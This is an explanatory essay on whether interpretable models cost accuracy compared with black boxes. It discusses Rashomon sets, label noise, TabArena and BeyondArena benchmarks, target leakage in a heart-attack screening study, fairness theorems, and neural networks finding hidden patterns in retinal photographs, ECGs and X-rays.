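Steerling-8B is the largest of these networks, and it is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. It answered 46% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%. In other tests, it solved 44% of school-level arithmetic problems and 8.5% of short programming exercises. The leading models often complete software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

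Most of this gap may have little to do with readability. Steerling's main training run used 320 graphics chips for about three weeks, far less computing than companies use to train the leading models. These results don't show how well a concept layer would work at that scale.

Even Steerling is readable only at its last step, because an ordinary transformer calculates the concept values. Gao and colleagues' networks are readable at a much deeper level, but the researchers have struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, around a hundredth of Steerling's size or less. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

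## Why accurate simple models often exist

Searching for an interpretable model can take weeks of an analyst's time, so it helps to know beforehand whether a good one is likely to exist. In 2001 Leo Breiman thought a good one was usually unlikely to exist. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods," he wrote, calling the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma.

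Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, disagreed in a published comment on Breiman's paper. As Rudin recounts, Hoadley had found that his models with 27 to 36 borrower characteristics all did equally well on test data. He tried adding adjustments for particular segments of borrowers, but nothing improved on a single large scorecard. A colleague had earlier trained a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception.

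That was a fair answer to one result from one company. Rudin now argues that Hoadley's experience is the norm, and that Breiman missed this partly because he counted only linear models and CART trees as simple. A linear model must change the score by the same amount for every extra year of age, but the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can follow that curve and still be short enough to write on a sheet of paper.

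Breiman also noted in his paper that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. He was criticizing statisticians who treated a well-fitting model as a picture of nature, since two statisticians could fit different models to the same data and draw different conclusions. Rudin uses the effect against him, arguing that if many different models are equally good, some of them are probably simple.

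### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose error is close to the lowest in that class:

R(F, θ) = all models f in F with error(f) ≤ error(f*) + θ

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class F whose error on the training data is within a margin θ of the error of f*, the model in F with the lowest training error. For example, if the best tree misclassifies 30% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 31%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

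According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability conflict when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. The size of the trade-off is then the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model anyway.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proved a theorem about when the set must contain simple models. It compares a complex class with a simpler class inside it, and it needs a way to measure the distance between two models. The conditions are:

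1. The loss has an upper limit and changes smoothly. If two models are a distance d apart, their losses on any case differ by at most K × d, where K is a fixed number.
2. For every good model in the complex class, the simple class has a model within a distance δ.
3. The Rashomon set of the complex class has room for B separate balls of radius δ, where a ball means all the models within δ of its centre.

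The Rashomon set then contains at least B simple models. By condition 2, each ball has a simple model within δ of the model at its centre. This simple model is inside the ball and therefore in the Rashomon set. The balls do not overlap, so the simple models are all different. By the same theorem, their training and test errors will be close if the simple class is small enough for the amount of data.

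Guaranteeing a single simple model requires much less. Suppose K is 1, δ is 0.01 and θ is 0.03. Any model within 0.01 of the best one has a loss at most 0.01 higher, which is inside the 0.03 margin, so the best model's simple neighbour must be in the set. The number of good models affects how many simple ones there are, but the existence of at least one depends mainly on condition 2.

A class of models can meet Condition 2 and still be too complicated for people to read. For example, a function that takes only ten values can approximate any risk between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, but the boundaries of the groups of people who get each value might be too complicated for anyone to describe. The theorem helps only if people can read the models in the simple class, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real methods and data. Condition 1 also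 rules out counting mistakes as the loss, because a tiny change in a predicted risk can move a person across the cut-off.

### Signs of a large Rashomon set

To test the theory, Semenova and colleagues ran five algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on 38 public datasets. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth 7 for each division of the data, with a margin of five percentage points. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the algorithms' accuracies were within about five points of one another, and all the models did nearly as well on new cases as on the training data. The algorithms sometimes had similar accuracies when the ratio was small too, so similar accuracy does not by itself show that the ratio is large.

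"Large" here meant roughly one tree in 10^39 or 10^40. Semenova and colleagues also calculated the chance that the simple class would include a good model if it were a random sample of the complex class. If 1% of complex models were good, a sample of 500 would have a 99.3% chance of including one. At one in 10^39, the sample would need about 5 × 10^39 models for the same chance. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for accurate simple models. The simple class has to be well spread among the good models, as condition 2 requires.

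The experiment suggests that an analyst can quickly run several standard algorithms to help decide whether to look for an interpretable model. If they all perform about equally well, that slower search is probably worthwhile. This test is only a rough guide, because a gap of five percentage points can still matter a great deal.

### How noise narrows the gap

Some outcomes depend partly on events that no database records. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again may depend on whether he finds a job next month. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this kind of noise is why datasets so often have many good models.

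Suppose one model is wrong in 5% of cases and a simpler one in 10%. Now flip 20% of the yes-or-no labels at random. A flip turns a wrong prediction into a right one and a right prediction into a wrong one, so if the share of flipped labels is ρ,

new error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × old error

| | Original labels | 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Better model's error | 5% | 23% |
| Simpler model's error | 10% | 26% |
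| Gap | 5 points | 3 points |
| Standard error of the better model's error, 500 test cases | 0.97 points | 1.88 points |
| Gap divided by that standard error | 5.1 | 1.6 |

With a margin of four points, the Rashomon set excludes the simpler model before the labels are flipped and includes it afterwards, because four points on the noisy labels correspond to 6.7 on the original ones. The analyst would need about 5,200 test cases instead of 500 to detect the gap as clearly as before.

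She can do better by comparing the models case by case. If they disagree on only 5% of cases, the gap after the flips is still about three standard errors of the difference. Noise makes a better model harder to recognise, but she may still find it with a careful test.

The better model's advantage also depends on what the flipped labels represent. If they represent chance events, such as a borrower losing her job, future outcomes will be just as unpredictable and the advantage is only three points. If they represent clerical errors, the better model is still right about five more borrowers in every hundred, and the bad records make its advantage look smaller. Semenova and colleagues suspect that real data contain both kinds of noise, and cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy.

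### From noise to a simpler model

Semenova and colleagues explain in four steps how noise leads to simple models. In the first step, noise increases the variance of the loss. This variance is e(1 − e) for a model with error e, so in the example it rises from 0.05 to 0.18 for the better model.

Higher variance then allows a larger gap between test and training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every model in the set is at most

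(2 / 3n) × ln(N/δ) + √((2σ² / n) × ln(N/δ))

where n is the number of training cases, N is the number of models whose expected error on new cases is within the margin, and σ² is the largest variance among them. With 10,000 cases, a million such models and 95% confidence, raising σ² from 0.05 to 0.18 raises the limit from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

In the third step, the analyst sees poor results on held-out data and switches to simpler models. The researchers simulated this by adding noise to four datasets and using cross-validation to choose the depth of a CART tree. As the noise increased, the selected trees became shallower. In a similar test with boosted trees, the selected models had fewer trees.

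Finally, good models make up a larger share of a simpler class of models than of a more complex one. Each extra level of depth adds far more bad decision trees than good ones, and the researchers prove that this share falls with depth under assumptions they consider typical. It also fell on 14 datasets as they increased the depth from 1 to 7. An analyst with many good models to choose from may find one that is even simpler.

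The third step does not always produce a readable model. Cross-validation selects the level of complexity that predicts best, so an analyst may go from 500 boosted trees to 100 and still have a black box. The theory is a reason to look for a simpler model, but it does not guarantee how far she can simplify before accuracy drops.

### Listing every good tree

Researchers can check part of this argument because decision trees are one of the few model classes for which a computer can list the whole Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues used a program called TreeFARMS to list this set for trees of depth 4 on 12 datasets. They flipped up to 25% of the labels, repeated each noise level 25 times, and listed the good trees again each time.

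On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. Data that were noisy from the start, such as the COMPAS records and FICO credit records, also had more good trees than cleaner data. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and the size of the set of good models rests mostly on experiments like these rather than on tight theoretical bounds.

Some of the trees on such a list are duplicates. A tree that checks debts and then missed payments can make the same decisions as one that checks them in the opposite order. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, note that duplicates often make up a large proportion of a Rashomon set. Their algorithm keeps one tree from each group of duplicates. It builds a short list of test cases on which the kept trees give different answers, so each new tree needs at most one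 full comparison. This is several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

Semenova and colleagues also counted the distinct sets of predictions that the good trees made. That number rose with noise too, so duplicates do not explain away the effect. On most datasets, the good trees disagreed with one another more often as noise increased. If a loan applicant would be approved under 70% of the distinct sets of predictions and refused under 30%, two sets chosen at random will disagree about her 42% of the time. The analyst's choice between equally accurate models could then decide whether she gets the loan.

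The lists contain trees that are nearly as good as the best tree of depth 4, but a boosted model might still beat all of them. Testing this requires a direct comparison with black boxes.

### What a restriction costs

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, leave interpretability undefined and assume only that somebody has marked some models in a class as interpretable before seeing the training data. The best model in the whole class is then at least as accurate as the best interpretable one, because the class includes the interpretable models.

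But an analyst with limited data rarely finds the best model in a class. The error she ends up with has two parts:

error = lowest possible error in the class + extra error from limited data

A restriction can raise the first part and reduce the second. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the extra error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.

| Past loans | Class | Lowest possible error | Extra error | Total |
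|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All models | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | Interpretable models | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 100,000 | All models | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 100,000 | Interpretable models | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |

Restricting the choice to interpretable models helps a small lender with few records but hurts a large lender with many. With enough data, an interpretable model can match a black box only if the best possible model of each kind has nearly the same error, and noise in the training records doesn't guarantee that, however much there is.

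Clean labels give the larger class of models a further advantage. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a class contains an almost perfect model, the class's extra error can shrink in proportion to the number of cases. A hundred times as much data then cuts the extra error to a hundredth instead of a tenth.

Rudin accepts that the Rashomon argument is weaker without noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair, for example, is not random. She says very complicated networks dominate vision and language for this reason, but "haven't made a dent" on noisy problems. Language fits this division less well than photographs do, because the next word of a sentence is often uncertain, yet large networks predict it far better than any short set of rules. Noise alone therefore does not make simple models competitive. There must also be a class of readable models that comes close to the complex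 class, and nobody has found one for text.

### A simple model that is hard to find

Even when an accurate simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, each a list of conditions. A lender might approve anyone who has low debts and no missed payments, or a long-held job and a high income, or large savings and a guarantor. A person can easily follow this rule, but earlier researchers proved that, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no fast algorithm can reliably find such a rule as the number of possible conditions grows.

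The same decisions can be written in a form that is much easier to learn. An applicant satisfies the rule exactly when every triple made by taking one condition from each of the three alternatives contains at least one true condition. With 20 possible conditions and their opposites, there are 40³ = 64,000 possible triples. If a perfect rule of the original kind exists, an algorithm can quickly find a set of triples that fits the data, although it may need many more examples. The result may contain thousands of triples, too many for anyone to read.

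In this case a short rule could make the same decisions as the black box, which has found no hidden pattern. The advantage of the black box is that a computer can find it. This is a worst-case result, like the one for optimal trees, but it means that the objection about difficult training can still hold even when a good interpretable model has been proved to exist.

### Whether simple models are unfair

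Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, object to simple models even when they lose little accuracy. They imagine an institution that ranks applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group and accepts the top ones. Applicants with the same characteristics are equally qualified whichever group they belong to, but the disadvantaged group has fewer people with the best characteristics. A simple rule ignores some characteristics and gives all applicants who match on the rest their average score.

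For example, suppose 150 loan applicants have a steady income, 100 from an advantaged group and 50 from a disadvantaged group. In the advantaged group, 80 have savings, and in the disadvantaged group, 20 do. In both groups, 95% of people with savings would repay a loan, and 80% of those without savings would. The lender can make 100 loans.

| Rule for choosing among the 150 | Expected loans repaid | Loans to the disadvantaged group |
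|---|---|---|
| Income only, chosen at random | 90.0 | 33.3 |
| Income, then advantaged group first | 92.0 | 0 |
| Income, then disadvantaged people with savings first | 90.4 | 38.5 |
| Income, then anyone with savings first | 95.0 | 20.0 |

The second row illustrates one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's two main results. A lender that sees every applicant's savings has no reason to ask which group the applicant belongs to. If a simple rule leaves out savings, group membership helps predict them, so a lender that wants more repayments gains by favouring the advantaged group.

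The third row illustrates the other result, that every simple rule has a more complicated alternative. However many applicants the institution accepts, the alternative is at least as good on both repayment and the disadvantaged group's share, and for at least one number of acceptances it is strictly better on both. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that the advantaged group's share rises steadily with the quality of the characteristics and that no two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average quality.

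The improved rule in the third row uses group membership, which the law may forbid. The rule in the fourth row is closer to what a lender would get from an accurate black box that ignores groups. It brings in the most repayments but gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than the income rule does. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's worked example shows the same pattern. Their theorem therefore does not imply that replacing a scorecard with an ordinary black box would make lending fairer.

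The problem also affects models that are not interpretable. A general version of the theorem covers any rule that ignores group membership and gives the same score to people with different true prospects. A neural network gives such people the same score whenever its data leave out something relevant, such as savings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan themselves note that the cost of collecting data and the usual precautions against overfitting also simplify models.

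The theorem does not quantify the loss, but Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) provide one measurement in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*. They searched for the best decision trees that kept the disparity between groups below a fixed limit, and compared them with other fair classifiers on popular datasets. At the same limit, the trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate on new cases than the best complex models. That is a substantial loss, although it applies to trees and might be smaller for additive models or scorecards.

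By the Rashomon argument, an analyst may have many equally accurate models and can partly remedy the problem by choosing the one that treats the groups most evenly. Rudin argues that people can detect and debate bias much more easily in an interpretable model than in a black box, a benefit that Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave out of their comparison.

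## Measured accuracy gaps on tabular data

If a black box uses patterns that an interpretable model misses, it should predict new cases more accurately. Researchers have tested this many times on tabular data. The gap they find depends on the data, the models they compare and how they measure it.

### Two early contests

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, together with Google and several universities, ran a contest using the records of about 10,000 home-equity credit lines. Entrants had to train a black box to predict which borrowers would fall behind on their payments, and then explain it. Rudin and Joanna Radin describe the result in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). Rudin's team at Duke University decided it did not need a black box. The team sorted the 23 variables into groups, such as those about late payments, calculated a risk score for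 each group, and combined the scores into a total risk. It found this additive model as accurate as the best black boxes.

The data suited such a model because lenders had spent decades refining variables such as the time since the last late payment. One of the 23 variables was itself a risk estimate that combined several markers. This probably left few further patterns for a black box to find.

The Fragile Families Challenge used much rawer data. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that 160 teams received almost 13,000 variables about more than 4,000 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four. A regression on four variables did only slightly worse.

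The 160 teams found no complicated patterns in those 13,000 variables that predicted the children's lives, though such patterns may exist. The teams could train on the outcomes of only about half the families, and a flexible model needs many examples to tell a real pattern from chance. The contest is therefore good evidence about small, noisy datasets but weak evidence about large ones.

### A screening study with 442,067 people

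Contests like these measure accuracy on whatever variables the organisers supply, some of which should not be there. Target leakage occurs when a model predicts an outcome from information that exists only because the outcome has happened. For example, a bank's records might show whether it passed an account to a debt collector. A model that used this information would predict default almost perfectly on old loans but be useless for new applicants, who have no such entry yet.

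In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured how much leakage can affect reported accuracy. They used a 2022 telephone survey of American adults to try to identify which of 442,067 respondents had ever had a heart attack. About 25,000 (5.7%) said they had been diagnosed with one. Earlier studies of this survey had repeatedly reported an AUROC of about 0.89.

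Two of the 39 variables, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, often follow a heart attack. The researchers trained ten models on all 39 variables, on the other 37, and on only the 15 that people could report without a clinician's help. The models included logistic regression, boosted trees, neural networks and two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN v2. Five of the ten appear below.

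| Model | All 39 variables | Without the two | 15 self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

Removing the two variables lowered every model's score by about 0.05 and left all ten within 0.0045 of one another. Given 1,000 random pairs, each with one person who had had a heart attack and one who had not, the EBM would rank about 843 correctly and TabICL, the best model, about 844. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.005 would be unimportant. By that standard, the EBM was no worse than any other model on any set of variables.

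The EBM was also much faster, scoring 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, whereas TabICL needed 19 minutes on a graphics card. When the researchers applied the 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, AUROC stayed within 0.002 of its earlier value.

The choice of variables therefore mattered about eleven times as much as the choice of model. A readable model can help people choose variables, because a doctor who sees that a CT scan raises the predicted risk may ask when the patient had it. But in this study, the researchers identified the two variables from the questionnaire before fitting any models. Leakage also inflated the readable models' scores as much as the others', so readability helps only if someone who knows the subject examines the model.

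Readable and opaque models shared another fault, which was that they missed more heart attacks in women than in men. At the screening threshold the researchers chose, the EBM detected 75% of women's past heart attacks and 89% of men's. XGBoost, an opaque boosted-tree model, had almost the same gap. Across repeated runs, editing the EBM's curves and adjusting its starting point for each sex cut the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 1.0. But giving men and women separate thresholds, which works with any black box, cut it to 1.3. The EBM's advantage was that its two-variable terms showed where sex entered the predictions, mainly in combination with age, general health and smoking.

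Some leakage may remain in the smaller sets of variables, since a heart attack can change a person's general health. The survey also excluded everyone who had died of a heart attack, and the models detected past heart attacks instead of predicting future ones. The two foundation models were older than the best ones available by late 2026. A newer model might find a pattern that these ten missed, although ten such different methods rarely agree this closely when they have all missed a strong pattern.

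### How tabular foundation models work

Tabular foundation models are the most serious challenge to the claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy. To train one, the developer generates a huge number of artificial tables, hides some of the outcomes and teaches a neural network to fill them in. A bank can then give the network its table of old loans and a new applicant's details, and get a prediction straight away without changing the network's weights. This works because the network has learned a general method of predicting from tables, which it applies to the bank's records.

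Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) report in *TabPFN-3* that their network learned only from artificial data and can handle a million training rows. In September 2026 the company Prior Labs released a successor with 220 million parameters. When this model assesses a loan applicant, nobody can follow its calculation from the applicant's debts to the prediction, which also depends on every old loan in the table.

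### What the TabArena rankings mean

Broad comparisons of additive and opaque models have reached different conclusions. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 training runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. Results from TabArena, a larger and continually updated benchmark, are less favorable to additive models.

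*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. The rejected datasets included duplicates, artificial data, tables made from images and datasets with obvious leaks. The remaining datasets had between 500 and 250,000 training rows. The researchers ran most models with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives, and also tested a weighted combination of the best versions. The EBM's developers helped choose its settings, so the comparison was fair to it.

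The board ranks models by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. Each dataset is a series of matches, and the model with the lower error on a given test wins. If model A's rating is G points below model B's, its expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(G/400))

An untuned random forest has a rating of 1,000 by definition. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* copied the official leaderboard on 10 June 2026, when the EBM was rated 1,272, LightGBM (a popular program for training boosted trees) 1,433 and TabPFN-3 1,673. With gaps of 161 and 401 points, the EBM should beat LightGBM about 28% of the time and TabPFN-3 about 9% of the time.

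The leaders have since moved further ahead. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) includes a September version of the leaderboard, on which the new model has 1866 points and LightGBM has 1404. The EBM is not listed, but if it is still about 160 points behind LightGBM, it would beat TabPFN-3.5 only about 3% of the time.

Prior Labs was rating its own product, and three of the four core maintainers that TabArena lists also contributed to TabPFN-3.5. But the benchmark's code is public, so a competitor could rerun the tests. The top entry, with 1910 points, is TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, a version that does extra computation for each prediction. Prior Labs keeps its method secret, so the most accurate model on the leaderboard is both proprietary and too complex for people to understand.

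Most of the gap between the EBM and the leader, TabPFN-3.5, has little to do with interpretability. LightGBM, which is opaque, trails TabPFN-3.5 by 462 points, nearly three times its lead over the EBM. An organisation that rejects EBMs for missing patterns should, by the same reasoning, reject boosted trees too.

### The size of the error gap

Elo counts wins regardless of their size. In the heart attack study, TabICL's average AUROC was 0.001 higher than the EBM's. If TabICL had won every match by that margin, the EBM's Elo rating would be as low as if it had lost every match by 0.1.

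TabArena also reports a measure of error gaps called improvability. For one dataset it is

(model's error − best model's error) / model's error

and the board shows the average over all 51. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is the amount by which AUROC falls short of 1. One of the maintainers, Lennart Purucker, in *New LBs*, posted data files from two versions of the board. The later one dates from the time of TabPFN-2.5 and has ratings close to those of June 2026.

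The table below illustrates improvability using a hypothetical but typical credit dataset, on which the EBM has an AUROC of 0.800 and the other models differ from it by the average amounts on the board. The last column shows how many defaulters each model would catch if it wrongly flagged 20% of the borrowers who would repay. I calculated these figures by assuming that the scores of defaulters and of other borrowers follow bell curves of equal width.

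| Model, tuned and combined | Elo | Improvability | AUROC | Caught per 1,000 defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 968 | 31.4% | 0.753 | 550 |
| EBM | 1280 | 15.3% | 0.800 | 640 |
| LightGBM | 1446 | 11.6% | 0.808 | 650 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 1622 | 5.0% | 0.822 | 680 |

The EBM has a poor win rate against LightGBM, which amounts to missing about ten more defaulters in every thousand. It misses about 40 more than TabPFN-2.5, and a linear model misses about 90 more than the EBM. People who argue that interpretable models are inaccurate often have linear models in mind, and on these datasets most of the accuracy loss comes from using a linear model instead of an EBM.

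The gap also varies widely between datasets. In the files from the board's launch in 2025, the EBM's average improvability was 14.6% but its median was 8.6%, so on half the datasets the best model reduced the EBM's error by no more than that. On a few, it reduced the error by much more. LightGBM's average was 8.6% and its median 4.0%. On one of the 51 datasets, an untuned EBM beat all 44 other entries.

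Improvability can exaggerate a gap when a problem is nearly solved. If one model has an AUROC of 0.997 and another 0.9985, the second has half the error, but a user would hardly notice the difference. Prior Labs found that two such datasets, one on contaminants in hazelnut spread and one on bankruptcies of Polish companies, accounted for most of the gap in improvability between its own model and a rival. The measure also compares each model with whichever entry did best on each dataset, which nobody could have known beforehand, so even the top entry in September had an improvability of 4.8%.

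Much of LightGBM's lead comes from tuning. With default settings, the EBM has 1207 points in Purucker's files and LightGBM has 1189, so the EBM should win slightly more than half their matches. But its improvability is a little worse, at 17.1% against 16.1%, because its losses tend to be larger than its wins. An organisation with nobody to tune its models would gain little by choosing LightGBM over an EBM.

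The highest-rated EBM entry combines many EBMs with different settings. If it averages their log-odds, a developer can still merge them into one set of curves, but if it averages their probabilities, the result is no longer exactly additive. A single tuned EBM is rated at about 1241 points.

The EBM falls further behind on larger datasets. On the 15 with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows, its rating is 1332 and LightGBM's is 1600, which implies a win rate of 18% instead of 28%. This fits the earlier argument that restricting a model's form helps when data are scarce and hurts accuracy more as they accumulate. Ratings based on 15 datasets are uncertain, though, and the EBM's could be more than 100 points higher or lower.

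### New hospitals, later years and larger tables

TabArena tests each model on a random held-out sample of the dataset it was trained on. Real predictions are often harder because the new data come from a different place or time. A hospital may buy a model trained on other hospitals' patients, and a bank uses last year's repayments to decide next year's loans. A flexible model might learn habits of one hospital's staff that are useless for predictions at another, and this would raise its score on a random test.

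*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a benchmark called BeyondArena to test such cases. The researchers kept 142 of 1,128 datasets, each with between 100 and a million training rows. When the real task was to predict for a new group, such as an unseen hospital or country, they put whole groups into the test set. When it was to predict the future, they tested only on later records. In their fraud example, an investigator looking for missed fraud among past transactions can use a randomly chosen test set, but a bank that wants to block new fraud needs to test on later transactions.

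The comparison covered 11 models, including three foundation models. The foundation models did best on small datasets and on those with randomly chosen test rows. They remained competitive when tested on later records if there were no more than 100,000 rows. On grouped data and very large tables, they did worse than tuned boosted trees and older kinds of neural network.

By September, Prior Labs had narrowed these gaps. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena, although tuned neural networks were still better on grouped, temporal and large datasets. On grouped and temporal datasets with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best older methods. For some grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its models each row's group label, which differs slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure.

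BeyondArena includes linear models but no EBM, so it cannot show whether additive models keep their accuracy better than black boxes at a new hospital. The heart attack study gives a little evidence on later records, since its EBM kept its accuracy from one year to the next, but so did all the black boxes. The safest conclusion from BeyondArena is that a black box's lead on random tests can shrink or disappear under the conditions in which an organisation will use the model. A seller who quotes TabArena has therefore not shown that its model will do better for a particular buyer.

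### When the gap is large enough to matter

The value of extra accuracy depends on how many decisions an organisation makes and what each mistake costs. Suppose 10,000 of the bank's 100,000 applicants a year would default. A model that catches 40 more of every thousand defaulters, like TabPFN-2.5 in the table, would catch 400 more a year. At the $500 assumed earlier for each wrong decision, the bank would save $200,000 a year. With the gap in the heart attack study, about two more in every thousand, it would save only about $10,000.

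| Gap between the EBM and the black box | Extra defaulters caught | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|
| As in the heart attack study | 20 | $10,000 |
| Average lead of LightGBM on TabArena | 100 | $50,000 |
| Average lead of TabPFN-2.5 on TabArena | 400 | $200,000 |

The bank would have to weigh these sums against the value of being able to follow the model. A single undetected leak could easily cost more than $10,000 a year, because the bank would be relying on accuracy that disappears when it uses the model on new applicants. The choice is harder at $200,000. Some applicants would also gain from the black box, since a lender that ranks borrowers better can approve more good ones for the same losses. But refused applicants would lose the ability to check the calculation, and the bank's accounts do not record that loss.

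If a small court decides 1,000 cases a year and 300 of the defendants are later rearrested, a gap of 40 in every thousand means 12 more correct warnings, which would raise accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. If the two models disagreed about 10% of cases, as in the earlier example of a regulator's test, the standard error of that difference would be about one point on a year's cases. The court would therefore need several years of records to be confident that the gap existed. Twelve cases matter when mistakes deprive people of their liberty, but a court that cannot tell whether the black box avoids those mistakes has a poor reason to give up a rule that defendants can check.

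Organisations cannot yet tell from a description of their data which row of the table applies to them. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested whether hundreds of measurable properties, such as the number of rows, the share of missing values and the strength of correlations between columns, could predict when foundation models would beat other models on TabArena's 51 datasets. Only one property was reliably associated with the foundation models' lead, and it did not help predict the winner on a dataset left out of the analysis. Useful rules may exist that the researchers could not detect with only 51 datasets. For now, analysts have to run both kinds of model on their own data.

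Foundation models have made that test much easier. On the September board, TabPFN-3.5 took about two seconds per 1,000 rows and needed no tuning, whereas an older version of the board lists almost 50 minutes per 1,000 rows for tuning an EBM on ordinary processors. A bank could therefore use the black box as Rudin allows, to find out how much accuracy is possible before deciding how much effort to put into an interpretable model. The free licence for TabPFN-3.5 permits internal evaluation but not production use or "competitive benchmarking for procurement decisions", so a public agency that wanted the comparison before buying a model might have to pay for a licence first.

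If the test shows a large gap, the analyst can examine the cases where the two models' predictions differ most. She may find a missing variable, a combination of two variables that the EBM left out, or a data leak that affected the black box more. Correcting either of the first two could raise the EBM's accuracy enough to close the gap, and correcting the leak could lower the black box's measured accuracy. The relevant gap is the one that remains after this work, measured on later records or new groups if the organisation will use the model on them. TabArena's automatic tuning does not include such work, so its averages are a starting estimate of how much accuracy an organisation that did the work would lose by using an interpretable model.

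## Hidden patterns in images, medical signals and text

The objection that interpretable models miss hidden patterns is strongest for images, medical signals and text. A photograph or an electrocardiogram contains far more features than anyone has named, whereas the columns of a table record what somebody already thought relevant, which leaves a black-box model limited room to find anything unsuspected. The best-known examples of hidden patterns come from medicine.

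### What networks found in eyes, hearts and chests

Eye specialists cannot normally tell a man's retina from a woman's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 people. The networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 in both groups. In the larger group, their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age for everyone.

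Doctors already know a patient's age and sex, so predicting heart disease from the photographs would be more useful. The network predicted major cardiovascular events within five years with an AUROC of 0.70. SCORE, a European risk calculator that needs only a few ordinary facts and measurements, reached 0.72. Only 150 people in the test group had such an event, too few to show which predicted better.

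Later networks confirmed that retinal photographs contain information about sex, but they did worse on less familiar patients. The model in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reached an AUROC of 0.93, but its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% at another hospital. The model in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from a mixed population of clinic patients and reached an AUROC of only 0.80.

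A recent model of retinal age has the same weakness. HealthDay's *AI model of retinal age can predict clinical aging* (2026) reports an average error of 2.8 years in internal tests, 3.4 years in an outside group of 135 eyes, and 8.6 years in another of 4,992. The researchers treat retinal age as a sign of how well a person is ageing, so some difference from the person's actual age may be informative. But an unfamiliar camera could also produce a large error, and the average does not distinguish between the two.

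Heart traces provide better evidence that a hidden pattern can help patients. In 2019 Zachi Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained a network to detect a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Cardiologists cannot reliably see this condition in the trace. In 2021 Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues published a randomised trial of the network with 22,641 adults. Doctors who received the network's results diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of their patients within 90 days, compared with 1.6% for doctors who did not. Doctors could act on a pattern they did not understand because an ultrasound scan would show whether each warning was correct. Rudin and colleagues exempt this kind of use from their argument, since a person can check the output.

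Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) found in *Reading Race* that standard neural networks can. The study is better known by its 2022 journal version, whose first author is Judy Gichoya. It used three large collections of X-rays and defined race as what patients reported, a social category rather than a biological one. The AUROC for identifying Black patients was 0.95 to 0.99 on new images from the collection used for training, and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from a different collection.

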